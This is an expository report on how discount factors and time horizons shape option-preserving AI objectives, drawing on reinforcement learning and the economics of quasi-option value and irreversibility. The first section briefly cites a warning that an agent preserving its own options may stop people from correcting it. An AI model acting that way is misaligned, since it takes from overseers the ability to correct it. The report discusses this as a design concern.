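# Choosing time horizons for AI objectives that preserve future options under irreversibility

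## What it means for an AI objective to preserve options, and where time horizons enter

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build an AI system to increase. Most objectives describe a task, such as reaching a location or winning a game. An option-preserving objective adds a term for the options that remain afterwards. An *option* is an outcome or goal that someone can still reach from the present state. Some of these objectives penalize the system for putting outcomes out of reach, and others reward it for leaving people with more goals they can attain. All of them contain a time horizon, usually as a discount factor. The horizon determines how much an option in the distant future counts relative to one that a person could use in the next few steps.

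The reason to preserve options is that the task description may be wrong or incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses a vase as its standard example. Designers can penalize knocking it over if they think of it beforehand, but they will not think of everything. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats design as a repeated game in which designers supply an objective, watch the agent pursue it, and then correct the objective. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, the next correction fixes the problem with little harm done, but correcting the objective will not repair an expensive machine the robot has broken. Breaking the machine also interferes with many possible objectives, since it could have made many kinds of widget, and the right objective is probably among them. An agent that stays able to pursue a broad range of goals will therefore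 often stay able to pursue the right one, even before anyone has specified it.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an assistant that acts for a while without knowing its true goal, which a person then reveals. The assistant is like a ride-hailing driver without a passenger, who does well to wait within quick reach of many likely customers. They proved that the best behaviour before the reveal trades off the average reward over all possible goals against the ability to pursue those goals once the assistant learns which one is true.

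Keeping options open has drawbacks and sometimes brings no benefit. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, points out that delaying can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to be better informed later or expects the action to become more worthwhile. (Economists call the gain from being able to use later information *quasi-option value*.) It also matters whose options the agent protects. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that an agent protecting its own ability to pursue goals may prevent people from correcting it. Penalties for lost options are still used, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one, but some newer proposals measure people's options instead of the agent's.

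Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models contains a less formal version of this worry. The company gives safety priority in case its attempt to instil good values fails. When Claude weighs harms that involve power, Anthropic asks it to consider how reversible they are. The constitution leaves this to judgement, without the discount rate or other number that a formal objective would need.

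### States, rewards and the discount factor

The formal work mostly uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Time advances in steps. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is just a number. The agent's aim is to make a weighted total of future rewards as large as possible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

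$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 35% of its value. With γ = 0.99, it keeps about 90%. Keeping γ below 1 also ensures that the total discounted reward is finite, even if bounded rewards continue forever.

The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on sum to 1/(1−γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. This is a rule of thumb, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an exact version, the smallest number of steps that covers all but a chosen share ε of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 5%, that is 299 steps. The first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the weight. The other 37% falls on later steps, which matters when a loss is permanent.

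The time covered by a horizon measured in steps depends on how long each step lasts. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a simulated rocket-type engine and varied the time between decisions. A fixed discount factor γ would have given each controller a different horizon in physical time, so they chose the physical horizon T_h first and computed γ = 1 − Δt/T_h, where Δt is the length of a step. For the same T_h of 10 time units, γ is 0.975 for a controller that acts every 0.25 units and 0.2 for one that acts every 8 units.

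OpenAI's engineers made the same conversion for a program that plays the video game Dota 2. A step there lasts 0.133 seconds, and in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) a discount factor of about 0.9993 corresponds to a horizon of 180 seconds. In a system that acts once a day, the same discount factor would give a horizon of almost four years. Long horizons make training harder because more actions could be responsible for each reward, as Holme and colleagues note. Still, the Dota program won more games when its developers lengthened the horizon, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains shrank.

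### Four horizons that are easy to confuse

People speak of "the" horizon of an AI system, but an option-preserving objective can involve at least four, and they need not agree.

One time horizon is how far the agent plans, or how many steps of consequences it works through before acting. In the 2019 experiments of Turner and colleagues, most of the agents searched nine steps ahead but used a discount factor of γ = 0.996, which gives an effective horizon of 250 steps. A nine-step search can serve that longer horizon because learned estimates of value stand in for whatever lies beyond the ninth step. Training can also have its own short window. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), the Dota program had a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, a horizon of roughly 14 minutes of play, while each training update traced errors back through only 2.1 seconds.

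How far ahead options count is a separate setting in the formula the designer uses to measure what is reachable. The 2022 theorem shows how much it can differ from the task's horizon. If the assistant has a fixed chance p of learning its true goal at each step, the discount factor for the waiting period falls to (1−p)γ, while the options it will have afterwards keep the original γ. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the effective horizon is about 9 steps for the waiting period and 100 steps for the value of the options. Someone who looked only at the smaller number would badly underestimate how much the distant future matters to this assistant's behaviour.

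Time also enters through people's own preferences about how soon their goals are met. Someone who plants an orchard accepts a wait of years, but an agent that measured options over one month would give the orchard almost no weight. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) rewards an AI system for human power, which is roughly how many goals people can reliably attain, and discounts delayed goals by a factor γ_h per step. A goal that a person is certain to reach in 50 steps counts for about 0.61 when γ_h is 0.99, and for about 0.005 when γ_h is 0.9. Any single value of γ_h is a simplification, since *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites many measurements showing that humans and animals do not discount at one constant rate.

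The last is how much future human choice counts relative to present choice. Heitzig and Potham give this a separate factor, γ_r. If γ_r is zero, the agent considers only what people can attain from the current state, although slow goals still count if γ_h is high. If γ_r is close to 1 and γ_h is low, the agent protects people's quick choices far into the future but gives slow projects almost no weight at any date. Either design could be called "long-term" or "short-term", depending on which factor is considered.

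### What makes a change irreversible

Sunstein (2010) observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time flows. A usable definition has to be narrower, so this report calls a change *irreversible* when nobody can undo it at any later time, or when undoing it would take so many resources or so long that it would make no practical difference.

The clause about cost matches recent work on software agents. In *Revisable by Design* (2026), an action counts as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation costs too much. But compensation is weaker than restoration. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent (or whoever it acts for) must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state.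 A public message fails the last condition because its readers still know what it said after the sender deletes it.

The clause about delay is less definite, because how long is too long depends on who is waiting. Climate scientists build this into their definition of irreversibility. The glossary in the IPCC's *AR6 WGI AnnexVII*, part of the UN climate panel's sixth assessment, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest. The same disturbance can therefore count as irreversible on a short time scale but not on a longer one.

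Discounting has a similar effect inside an AI objective. Suppose an action removes something worth one unit per step, which then returns after 44 steps. At γ = 0.9, the discounted loss is 99% as large as if the thing never returned. At γ = 0.99 it is 36% as large, and at γ = 0.999 about 4%. An agent with γ = 0.9, a horizon of about ten steps, therefore has almost no reason to prefer a slow recovery to none. Calling a change "irreversible" in the specification does not help if, after discounting, permanence adds almost nothing to the loss.

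### Two paths

Heitzig and Potham measure choice in bits. A person who can attain any one of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits. Four goals give 2 bits, two goals give 1 bit, and a single possible outcome gives 0 bits, because it leaves no choice.

An agent can take one of two paths. Path A gives a person 2 bits of choice for three steps and 0 bits ever after. Path B gives 1 bit for ever. There is no uncertainty and nothing to learn along the way. Let the agent add up the discounted bits:

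$$A = 2 + 2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 = \frac{2(1-\gamma^3)}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The denominators are the same, so A has the higher value when 2(1−γ³) is greater than 1, or equivalently when γ³ is less than one half. This means γ is below about 0.794 and the effective horizon is below about 4.8 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Path A (bits) | Path B (bits) | Agent takes |
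|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.00 | A |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.38 | 3.33 | A |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4.63 | 4.00 | A |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.42 | 10.00 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5.94 | 100.00 | B |

In the row for γ = 0.75, the agent takes path A even though its effective horizon of four steps extends past the moment when the person loses all choice. The agent avoids path A only if the steps after the loss carry enough weight to outweigh the extra bit before it.

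The threshold rises if path A's rich period lasts longer or offers more options. If the period lasts 300 steps instead of three, the agent accepts permanent loss at any effective horizon below about 433 steps. If it still lasts three steps but offers 10 bits (1,024 goals), the threshold rises from 4.8 steps to about 29.

Changing the length of a step can also reverse the choice, even when γ and the person's situation stay the same. Suppose path A's rich period lasts three days and γ = 0.99. If the agent counts in days, its horizon is 100 days and path B scores much higher. If it counts in hours, the rich period lasts 72 steps, γ⁷² is about 0.485, and path A scores slightly higher, 103 bits to 100.

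A larger γ always favours the lasting option in this example, but not in general. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which peaks at γ = 0.5 and is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The agent goes right for intermediate values of γ and left for very small and very large ones. A designer who sees the same behaviour at two discount factors therefore cannot assume that it holds between them.

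*General Discounting versus Average Reward* observes that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one, so no value of γ is far-sighted enough for every task. The 300-step version of path A shows how to build such a case. A designer can calculate which of the two paths a given γ favors, whether it is 0.7 or 0.99, but the calculation can't establish which γ is right. Choosing a time horizon therefore means finding other grounds for preferring one value to another.

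## The value of waiting to learn: quasi-option value, 1964 to 1989

Economists worked out a precise reason for keeping options open decades before anyone included option preservation in an AI objective. When a step is irreversible and better information is on its way, only someone who waits can use that information to decide whether to take the step. The argument involves a time horizon because waiting means giving up a gain now for a better decision later.

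### Parks, hospitals and wilderness

The idea grew out of a question about services that people might want but rarely use. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that society may benefit from subsidizing some goods that private firms cannot provide at a profit, such as national parks, hospitals and urban transit. People buy these services infrequently and unpredictably, and restarting a closed provider is expensive or impossible. Someone with no plans to visit a park might still pay something to keep it available, but the park cannot collect that money through ticket sales.

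Economists called this extra willingness to pay "option value" and later traced it to risk aversion. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that it is a premium on top of the expected value of using the service. People who care only about averages would pay only that expected value. So Weisbrod's argument depends on how people feel about risk, not on learning.

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, brought irreversibility into the analysis. His 1958 book with Otto Eckstein on river development compared rival plans for dams in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River, and treated the beauty of wilderness as outside the economic calculation. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, describes how Krutilla changed course in the 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered". A landscape that is preserved now can still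 be developed later, but developing it rules out preservation. A cost-benefit analysis that ignores this asymmetry will lean towards development.

Krutilla also argued that demand for wild places was rising, and that technology keeps producing substitutes for timber and ore but cannot produce one for a canyon. Wild places therefore become more valuable over time relative to what development produces. This would be a reason for caution even if there were nothing left to learn.

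In a short companion piece, Krutilla (1967) considered a public agency that decides cases one at a time and always sides with the majority's taste. Each decision may look reasonable, yet unique environments disappear one by one. Krutilla proposed planning for the landscapes as a system. An AI system that assesses each of its actions separately could make the same mistake.

### Two periods and two decision rules

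In 1974 Claude Henry and, separately, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher turned the asymmetry into a mathematical result. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, started from a complaint by another economist, Allen Kneese, that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. The version in Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, is easier to follow than the originals, and its assumptions are these:

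- A planner decides how much of a wild tract to develop now and how much to develop in a second period. Nobody can undo development.
- The planner knows what development would bring today. The second-period benefits depend on something unknown, θ.
- The planner maximizes expected benefits. No aversion to risk is needed.
- Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

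Write B₁(0) and B₁(1) for the first-period benefits of leaving the tract wild and of developing it, and B₂(0,θ) and B₂(1,θ) for the same benefits in the second period. A planner who does not expect to learn θ values leaving the tract alone for now at

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\; E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

A planner who expects to learn θ before the second decision values it at

$$\hat V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\; B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

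Both planners put the same value on developing now, B₁(1) + E[B₂(1,θ)], because it leaves no later choice that information could improve. Each planner develops now if that value is higher than the one they put on leaving the tract alone.

The formulas differ only in the order of two operations. The first planner averages over θ and then picks one course to follow whatever θ turns out to be. The second sees θ and then picks the better course for that case. The second planner can't do worse on average, since it is always possible to disregard the news and follow the first planner's course. *Quasi-option value* is the difference:

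$$QOV = \hat V(0) - V^*(0) \ge 0$$

Replacing uncertain benefits with their averages therefore biases the choice toward development, because it can make leaving the tract alone look worse than it is but never changes the value of developing now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, report that Arrow and Fisher proposed correcting this bias with a notional tax on development. If the tax equaled the quasi-option value, a planner who works with averages would reach the right decision.

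The prospect of research favours preservation until the results are in, even though the results may support development. Graham-Tomasi takes the case of a tropical rainforest whose medicinal and ecological worth is poorly known. Research may show that the forest is worth less than people now believe, in which case the planner can still log it.

Henry called the general result the *irreversibility effect*. Rauchs and Willinger (1996) write in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* that a rational agent who anticipates more information before making future choices will take a less irreversible position today. They tested this in a laboratory, presenting the first choice to subjects as a portfolio decision and the later one as an investment decision, and the results strongly supported it. This is evidence about how people behave when they expect to learn, but whether they are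 right to wait depends on the numbers in the particular decision.

### A worked example

Suppose developing now brings an immediate gain of 2. In the next period, development is worth either +10 or −10, with equal chance, and wild land is worth 0. The planner learns which value development has before making the second decision. Let δ be the discount factor for the whole wait between the two periods.

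$$\text{Develop now: } 2 + \delta\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 10 - \tfrac12 \cdot 10\right) = 2$$

$$\text{Wait: } \delta\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0\right) = 5\delta$$

A planner who ignores learning expects a second-period benefit of zero whether or not the land is developed, so they develop and take the 2. A planner who expects to learn knows that waiting captures the +10 and avoids the −10. The quasi-option value is 5δ, so this planner waits whenever 5δ exceeds 2, that is, when δ exceeds 0.4.

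The size of the good outcome does not affect the threshold. If it were +20 instead of +10, developing now would yield 2 + 5δ and waiting would yield 10δ, so the planner would again wait only if δ exceeded 0.4. A planner who waits still collects the good outcome in the second period, so the benefit of waiting comes from avoiding the bad outcome. The formula in Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper has the same property. A designer who wants an agent to wait at the right times should therefore worry most about how accurately it estimates the chance and size of the bad outcome.

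In 1989 Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case based on a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in a remote mountain region of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major corn viruses, and clearing its habitat would have ended the chance of breeding a new crop from it. They gave preservation a 25% chance of producing any benefit, with a best case of $6.82 billion. Expected future benefits were $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation, and the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. A planner who accounts for learning should preserve the habitat unless development's current benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. Someone who ignored learning would develop for any positive excess, so learning changes the decision only when the excess is between zero and $0.328 billion.

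Few people have estimated quasi-option value from data. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation. But the effect mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and allowing for the rising relative value of scarce forest, which was Krutilla's other argument. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they implicitly required for giving up a year in which to learn was more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The two studies measured different quantities by different methods, so they don't support a general figure.

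### A positive quasi-option value is not an instruction to wait

Quasi-option value is never negative, but an irreversible step can still be worth taking without delay. Arrow and Fisher made this point in their original paper. They wrote, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual. In 1984 the economist A. Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

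Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, separated quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker does overall by being able to learn. Quasi-option value is the value of information *conditional on not developing now*. It measures how much learning would help someone who had already decided to wait, even if waiting is a bad idea. The example shows how far apart the two can be:

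| δ | Developing now | Waiting (equal here to quasi-option value) | Overall value of information | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | Develop |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Wait |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | Wait |

At δ = 0.2 the quasi-option value is 1, but the planner does best to develop at once. The information is then worth nothing because the planner has no choice left to make. At δ = 0.9 the planner does best to wait, and the expected payoff is 2.5 higher than the 2 available without learning.

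Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, states the complete rule. Acting now is strictly better only if the project's net present value, compared with never doing it, is greater than the quasi-option value plus a second term that Traeger calls the simple option value. The second term is what a decision-maker would gain from being able to act later *without* having learned anything. It is zero in the example above, because the average later benefit is zero, but it often isn't. In one of Traeger's own examples, a project costs 1 and turns out to be worth 4 or 0 with equal chance. Its net present value is 1, its simple option value is δ and its quasi-option value is δ/2, so waiting is better only if 1.5δ exceeds 1, or δ exceeds two thirds. The quasi-option value is positive on both sides of that line. (Economists who study investment define a related quantity, the real option, which leads to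 thresholds for how large a gain must be.)

### Why the horizon has to reach the answer

Steep discounting can lead an agent to give up the option to wait, just as ignoring future learning can. Discounting shrinks the benefit of waiting, which comes later, and leaves the immediate gain at full size. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.3 may know that the truth will come out next period and that half the time it will regret having developed, but it still develops because the discounted benefit of waiting is only 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

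Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. An agent that works with averages compares 2 with 0 and develops at every value of δ, so lengthening its horizon doesn't change its choice. An agent that models learning correctly but discounts too steeply needs a longer horizon. Better forecasts of what it will learn won't help unless they change its estimate of the stakes.

The δ in the example covers the whole wait, whereas a designer usually sets a discount factor γ for each step. If the answer arrives after n steps, then δ = γⁿ. For a wait of 10 steps, γⁿ exceeds 0.4 only if γ is above about 0.912, an effective horizon of about 11 steps. For a wait of 100 steps, γ has to be above about 0.991, a horizon of about 110 steps. More generally, suppose acting now brings a gain g, and waiting would avoid an expected loss L that falls when the answer arrives. For long waits, the agent waits only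 if its effective horizon is longer than roughly

$$\frac{n}{\ln(L/g)}$$

where ln is the natural logarithm and L is larger than g. In the example L is 5 and g is 2. Raising L to 50 cuts the required horizon for a 100-step wait from 110 steps to about 32. Lowering it to 2.5 raises the requirement to about 449 steps. If L is no larger than g, no horizon makes waiting worthwhile, and the agent should act.

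If an agent acts once a minute and a person can answer its question within a day, the answer could take 1,440 steps to arrive. With the example's payoffs and γ = 0.99, going ahead is worth 2 and waiting for the answer is worth about three millionths. With γ = 0.999, the effective horizon is almost 17 hours, but waiting is worth only 1.18, so the agent still goes ahead. With γ = 0.9999, waiting is worth 4.33, so the agent waits.

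This gives designers a basis for choosing γ that the two-path example could not. They can ask how long it will take people to learn more, and how much is at stake compared with the gain from acting at once. The answer sets a minimum γ only for the purpose of keeping options open until people learn more. Nothing was uncertain in the two-path example, so quasi-option value would be zero on both paths, and an agent that maximized only that value would have no reason to protect the person's long-run options. An objective that counts options in bits gives them value even when nobody will learn anything, and that value needs a separate justification.

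### What the model assumes

In *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, Mäler and Fisher concede that the results rest on fairly strong assumptions, though they find them plausible as a first approximation in many real cases. Three of these assumptions concern the information.

In the example, finding out costs nothing. In practice somebody has to pay for the research, and Fisher and Hanemann noted in 1985 that it is not worth buying if it costs more than its expected value. If finding out cost 1 in the example, paid at the start, waiting would yield 5δ − 1 and the threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. For an AI system that asks people for guidance, the cost includes their time.

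The information also arrives in full before the second decision. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance. If there is a 50% chance that the truth comes out in time, waiting yields 2.5δ and the threshold doubles to 0.8. If the chance is 40% or less, the planner should never wait, however patient. A planner with a long horizon therefore still needs a realistic estimate of whether an answer will come.

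The information also comes from outside, whatever the planner does. This is true for the previous section's assistant, which waits for a person to reveal its goal, if the person will reveal it regardless of how the assistant behaves. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. They thought it was the more relevant case for wilderness, where biologists can study plants without anyone clearing the land. Their counterexample was oil off the California coast, where companies drill exploratory wells to learn whether a deposit is worth exploiting. When only development can produce the information, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development now.

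The model also implicitly assumes that whoever makes the second decision will make it well. If that person ignores the new information or no longer has control, the calculation overstates the value of waiting. The proof also relies on an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann found that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop any fraction of the tract, and most actions available to an AI system also come in degrees.

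## When learning does not favour waiting: results from 1979 to 2003

In the model that Arrow and Fisher introduced in 1974, expecting to learn can only strengthen the case for leaving the land wild. Over the next three decades, economists found that this result depends heavily on the choice being all or nothing. When an agent can choose how much to commit, or when waiting has irreversible effects of its own, expecting to learn can be a reason to commit more today.

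### When a larger set of options is worth more

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a set of options and later pick one item from it. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they consider every set at least as good as any smaller set inside it. Kreps added one more condition: if some extra items bring no benefit to a set, they bring none to a larger set either. Anyone who meets both conditions behaves as if they valued a set A at

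$$V(A) = \sum_s \max_{x \in A} u(x,s)$$

Each s is a taste the person might have later, and u(x,s) is item x's value to them under that taste, weighted by the taste's probability. The planner who expects to learn makes the same calculation, except that here the person is uncertain about their own future tastes.

Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant today, and by the evening they will want either fish or chicken, with equal chance. If they want fish, fish will be worth 4 to them and chicken 0. If they want chicken, chicken will be worth 3 and fish 1. On average, a restaurant that serves only fish is worth 2.5 to them, one that serves only chicken is worth 1.5, and one that serves both is worth 3.5. The diner's strict preference for the third restaurant over each of the others shows that they don't yet know what they will want, because someone who was sure of wanting fish would gain nothing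 from the chicken.

If the restaurant adds a soup worth 2 under either taste, V stays at 3.5 because the diner will never choose the soup. Under an objective that counts options in bits, three dishes would score 0.58 bits higher than two. Unlike Kreps's measure, such an objective therefore gives credit for options that nobody will want, although a designer who can't list people's future tastes may have to count options anyway.

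An extra option can make someone worse off. A person trying to stop smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes, which breaks Kreps's first condition. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theory to people who prefer to commit in some circumstances and to stay flexible in others. It also showed that a person's choices among sets of options essentially determine which future tastes the person is allowing for. Kreps's model had left this open.

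In Kreps's model an option is either in the set or not. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, allowed for the cost of switching. A position is more flexible if it gives access to a wider range of later positions at any given cost. Cash, for example, is more flexible than a house. They related the value of this flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive, since an agent whose beliefs will barely change gains little from being able to switch cheaply.

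### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out when better information reduces today's commitment. The agent chooses a level of commitment x, receives a message, and then makes a second choice y from the set C(x) that x has left open. Finally the truth comes out. Let π be the agent's beliefs after the message, with π_i the probability of possible truth z_i. The best payoff it can then expect is

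$$J(x,\pi) = \max_{y \in C(x)} \sum_i \pi_i\, U(x,y,z_i)$$

where U is the payoff. The condition concerns the marginal value of commitment, ∂J/∂x, which is how much J changes when x rises slightly:

- If ∂J/∂x is concave in π, better information lowers the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If ∂J/∂x is convex in π, better information raises the best x or leaves it unchanged.
- If it is neither, some improvements in information raise x and others lower it.

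Epstein counted one source of messages as better than another if it would serve every possible decision-maker at least as well. A better source doesn't change the agent's average belief, but it spreads out the beliefs the agent may end up with. If the return to an extra unit of commitment is a concave function of those beliefs, spreading them out lowers the average return, so the agent commits less. Better information therefore discourages commitment when news would be worth less to an agent that had committed more.

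This is always true of an all-or-nothing choice. In the previous section's example, developing now gains 2, and development next period is worth +10 or −10. Let p be the probability of +10. The advantage of developing now over waiting is

$$2 + \delta(20p-10) - \delta\max\{20p-10,\,0\} = 2 + \delta\min\{20p-10,\,0\}$$

The advantage rises in a straight line as p increases to one half, then stays flat, so it is concave in p. With no news, p stays at one half and the advantage is 2. With full news, p becomes 0 or 1, so the advantage is 2 − 10δ or 2 and averages 2 − 5δ. A message that is right 75% of the time moves p to 0.25 or 0.75, and the advantage averages 2 − 2.5δ. The pattern does not depend on these payoffs, since news can only help an agent that has waited.

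### Committing by degrees

Some graded choices give the same result. Epstein considered a planner who can pave over any fraction of a tract of farmland to build highways, now or later, but can never turn highway back into farmland. The better the information the planner expects, the less they should pave today. But better information affects today's decision only if some of what the planner might learn would make them want to pave more and some would make them wish they had paved less.

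In Epstein's savings problem, the prospect of learning can reduce saving, even though spending is irreversible and saving keeps options open. A person divides their wealth between three periods, and the return on second-period savings is uncertain. Expecting news about that return gives them a reason to carry over more wealth, because they will be able to use it better. But it also makes the future less worrying, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on the person's relative risk aversion α, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they grow richer.

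The table applies Epstein's formulas to a case with no discounting, no return on first-period savings, and a second-period return that multiplies savings by 4 or ¼ with equal probability.

| Relative risk aversion α | Share saved at first, no news coming | Share saved at first, full news coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 70.3% |

The differences are small, but the sign changes at α = 1. For α above 1, news is worth more to someone who has saved less, because a mistake hurts a poorer person more. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later reply to this literature, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized. Consistent with this reasoning, it shows that the effect holds whenever information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. It also finds that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift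 consumption between periods, which in Epstein's savings problem means a high α.

A commitment can also make later news more useful. In another of Epstein's examples, a firm must order machines before it learns the price of its product, but hires workers after learning more. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm should order fewer machines and adjust its workforce later. If workers are of little use without machines, better information can justify ordering more machines, since only a well-equipped firm can take advantage of a high price. An AI system that avoided every commitment could likewise leave people unable to use what they learn.

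### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Climate policy is a natural test because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and researchers expect to learn more about the damage. Several economists had concluded that the prospect of learning calls for larger emissions cuts now. But cutting emissions can be irreversible too. Kolstad (1996) weighed the two irreversibilities against each other in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. A society may want to emit less today in case the damage proves severe, or to invest less in pollution control in case the damage proves mild and the equipment was a waste.

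*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes an earlier three-period model by Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. If society can recover the cost of its controls, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions, as in the 1974 result. If at least part of that cost is sunk, faster learning can call for either lower or higher initial emissions. Pindyck's examples of sunk costs are scrubbers that coal-burning utilities have to install and working machines that firms have to scrap. Leaving these costs out of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis biases it towards adopting the policy, while leaving out permanent damage biases it against adoption.

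One response is to be cautious in a way that can be reversed. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* uses a climate model to suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. The government can let a temporary tax lapse if the damage turns out to be small.

In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether the prospect of learning favours more or less caution. They derived a separate sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an existing empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information called for *smaller* emissions cuts now. This result comes from one 1990s model and is a poor guide to how much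 to cut today, but it refutes the general claim that the prospect of more learning, combined with lasting damage, must favour more caution.

The amount of uncertainty also matters. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty about the environment is small, but they found that large uncertainty can justify cutting emissions immediately. In *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003), the permanence of climate change adds value to early action as long as there is some chance that people will later want to undo more than they can. An AI objective that penalized every irreversible change equally would ignore this condition and penalize even changes that nobody will ever want to reverse.

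### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explained why the warming models behave this way. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. The harm depends on the total they have consumed, including a fraction of what they consumed in the first period. Past consumption therefore does more than restrict later choices, because it makes people worse off directly. Let v be the value people place on final consumption. Two measures of its curvature determine the result:

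$$A = -\frac{v''}{v'}, \qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

Absolute risk aversion, A, measures how strongly people dislike a gamble. Absolute prudence, P, measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier. Better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion, P ≥ 2A. This condition is also sufficient when the risk is small or has two possible outcomes, and for a common family of functions v. Outside that family, there is always some risk for which better information leads to less caution.

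Expecting to learn has two opposing effects on current consumption, even if nothing is irreversible. People who will be better informed can expect to manage the risk better, so they feel richer and consume more now. But they will also respond more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future consumption more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now. With constant relative risk aversion α, A is α/c and P is (α+1)/c, so the condition becomes α ≤ 1, the same boundary as in Epstein's savings problem. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of α range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence does not establish that people meet the condition.

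They then added irreversibility by preventing people from removing the toxic stock faster than it decays. In a numerical example, they varied the news from useless to informative enough to shift the odds from 50:50 to 70:30. With α = 0.5, moving from the least to the most informative news cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With α = 1, news had no effect until it was informative enough for the constraint to matter, after which consumption fell. With α = 2 and the constraint in place, slightly more informative news sometimes lowered consumption and sometimes raised it.

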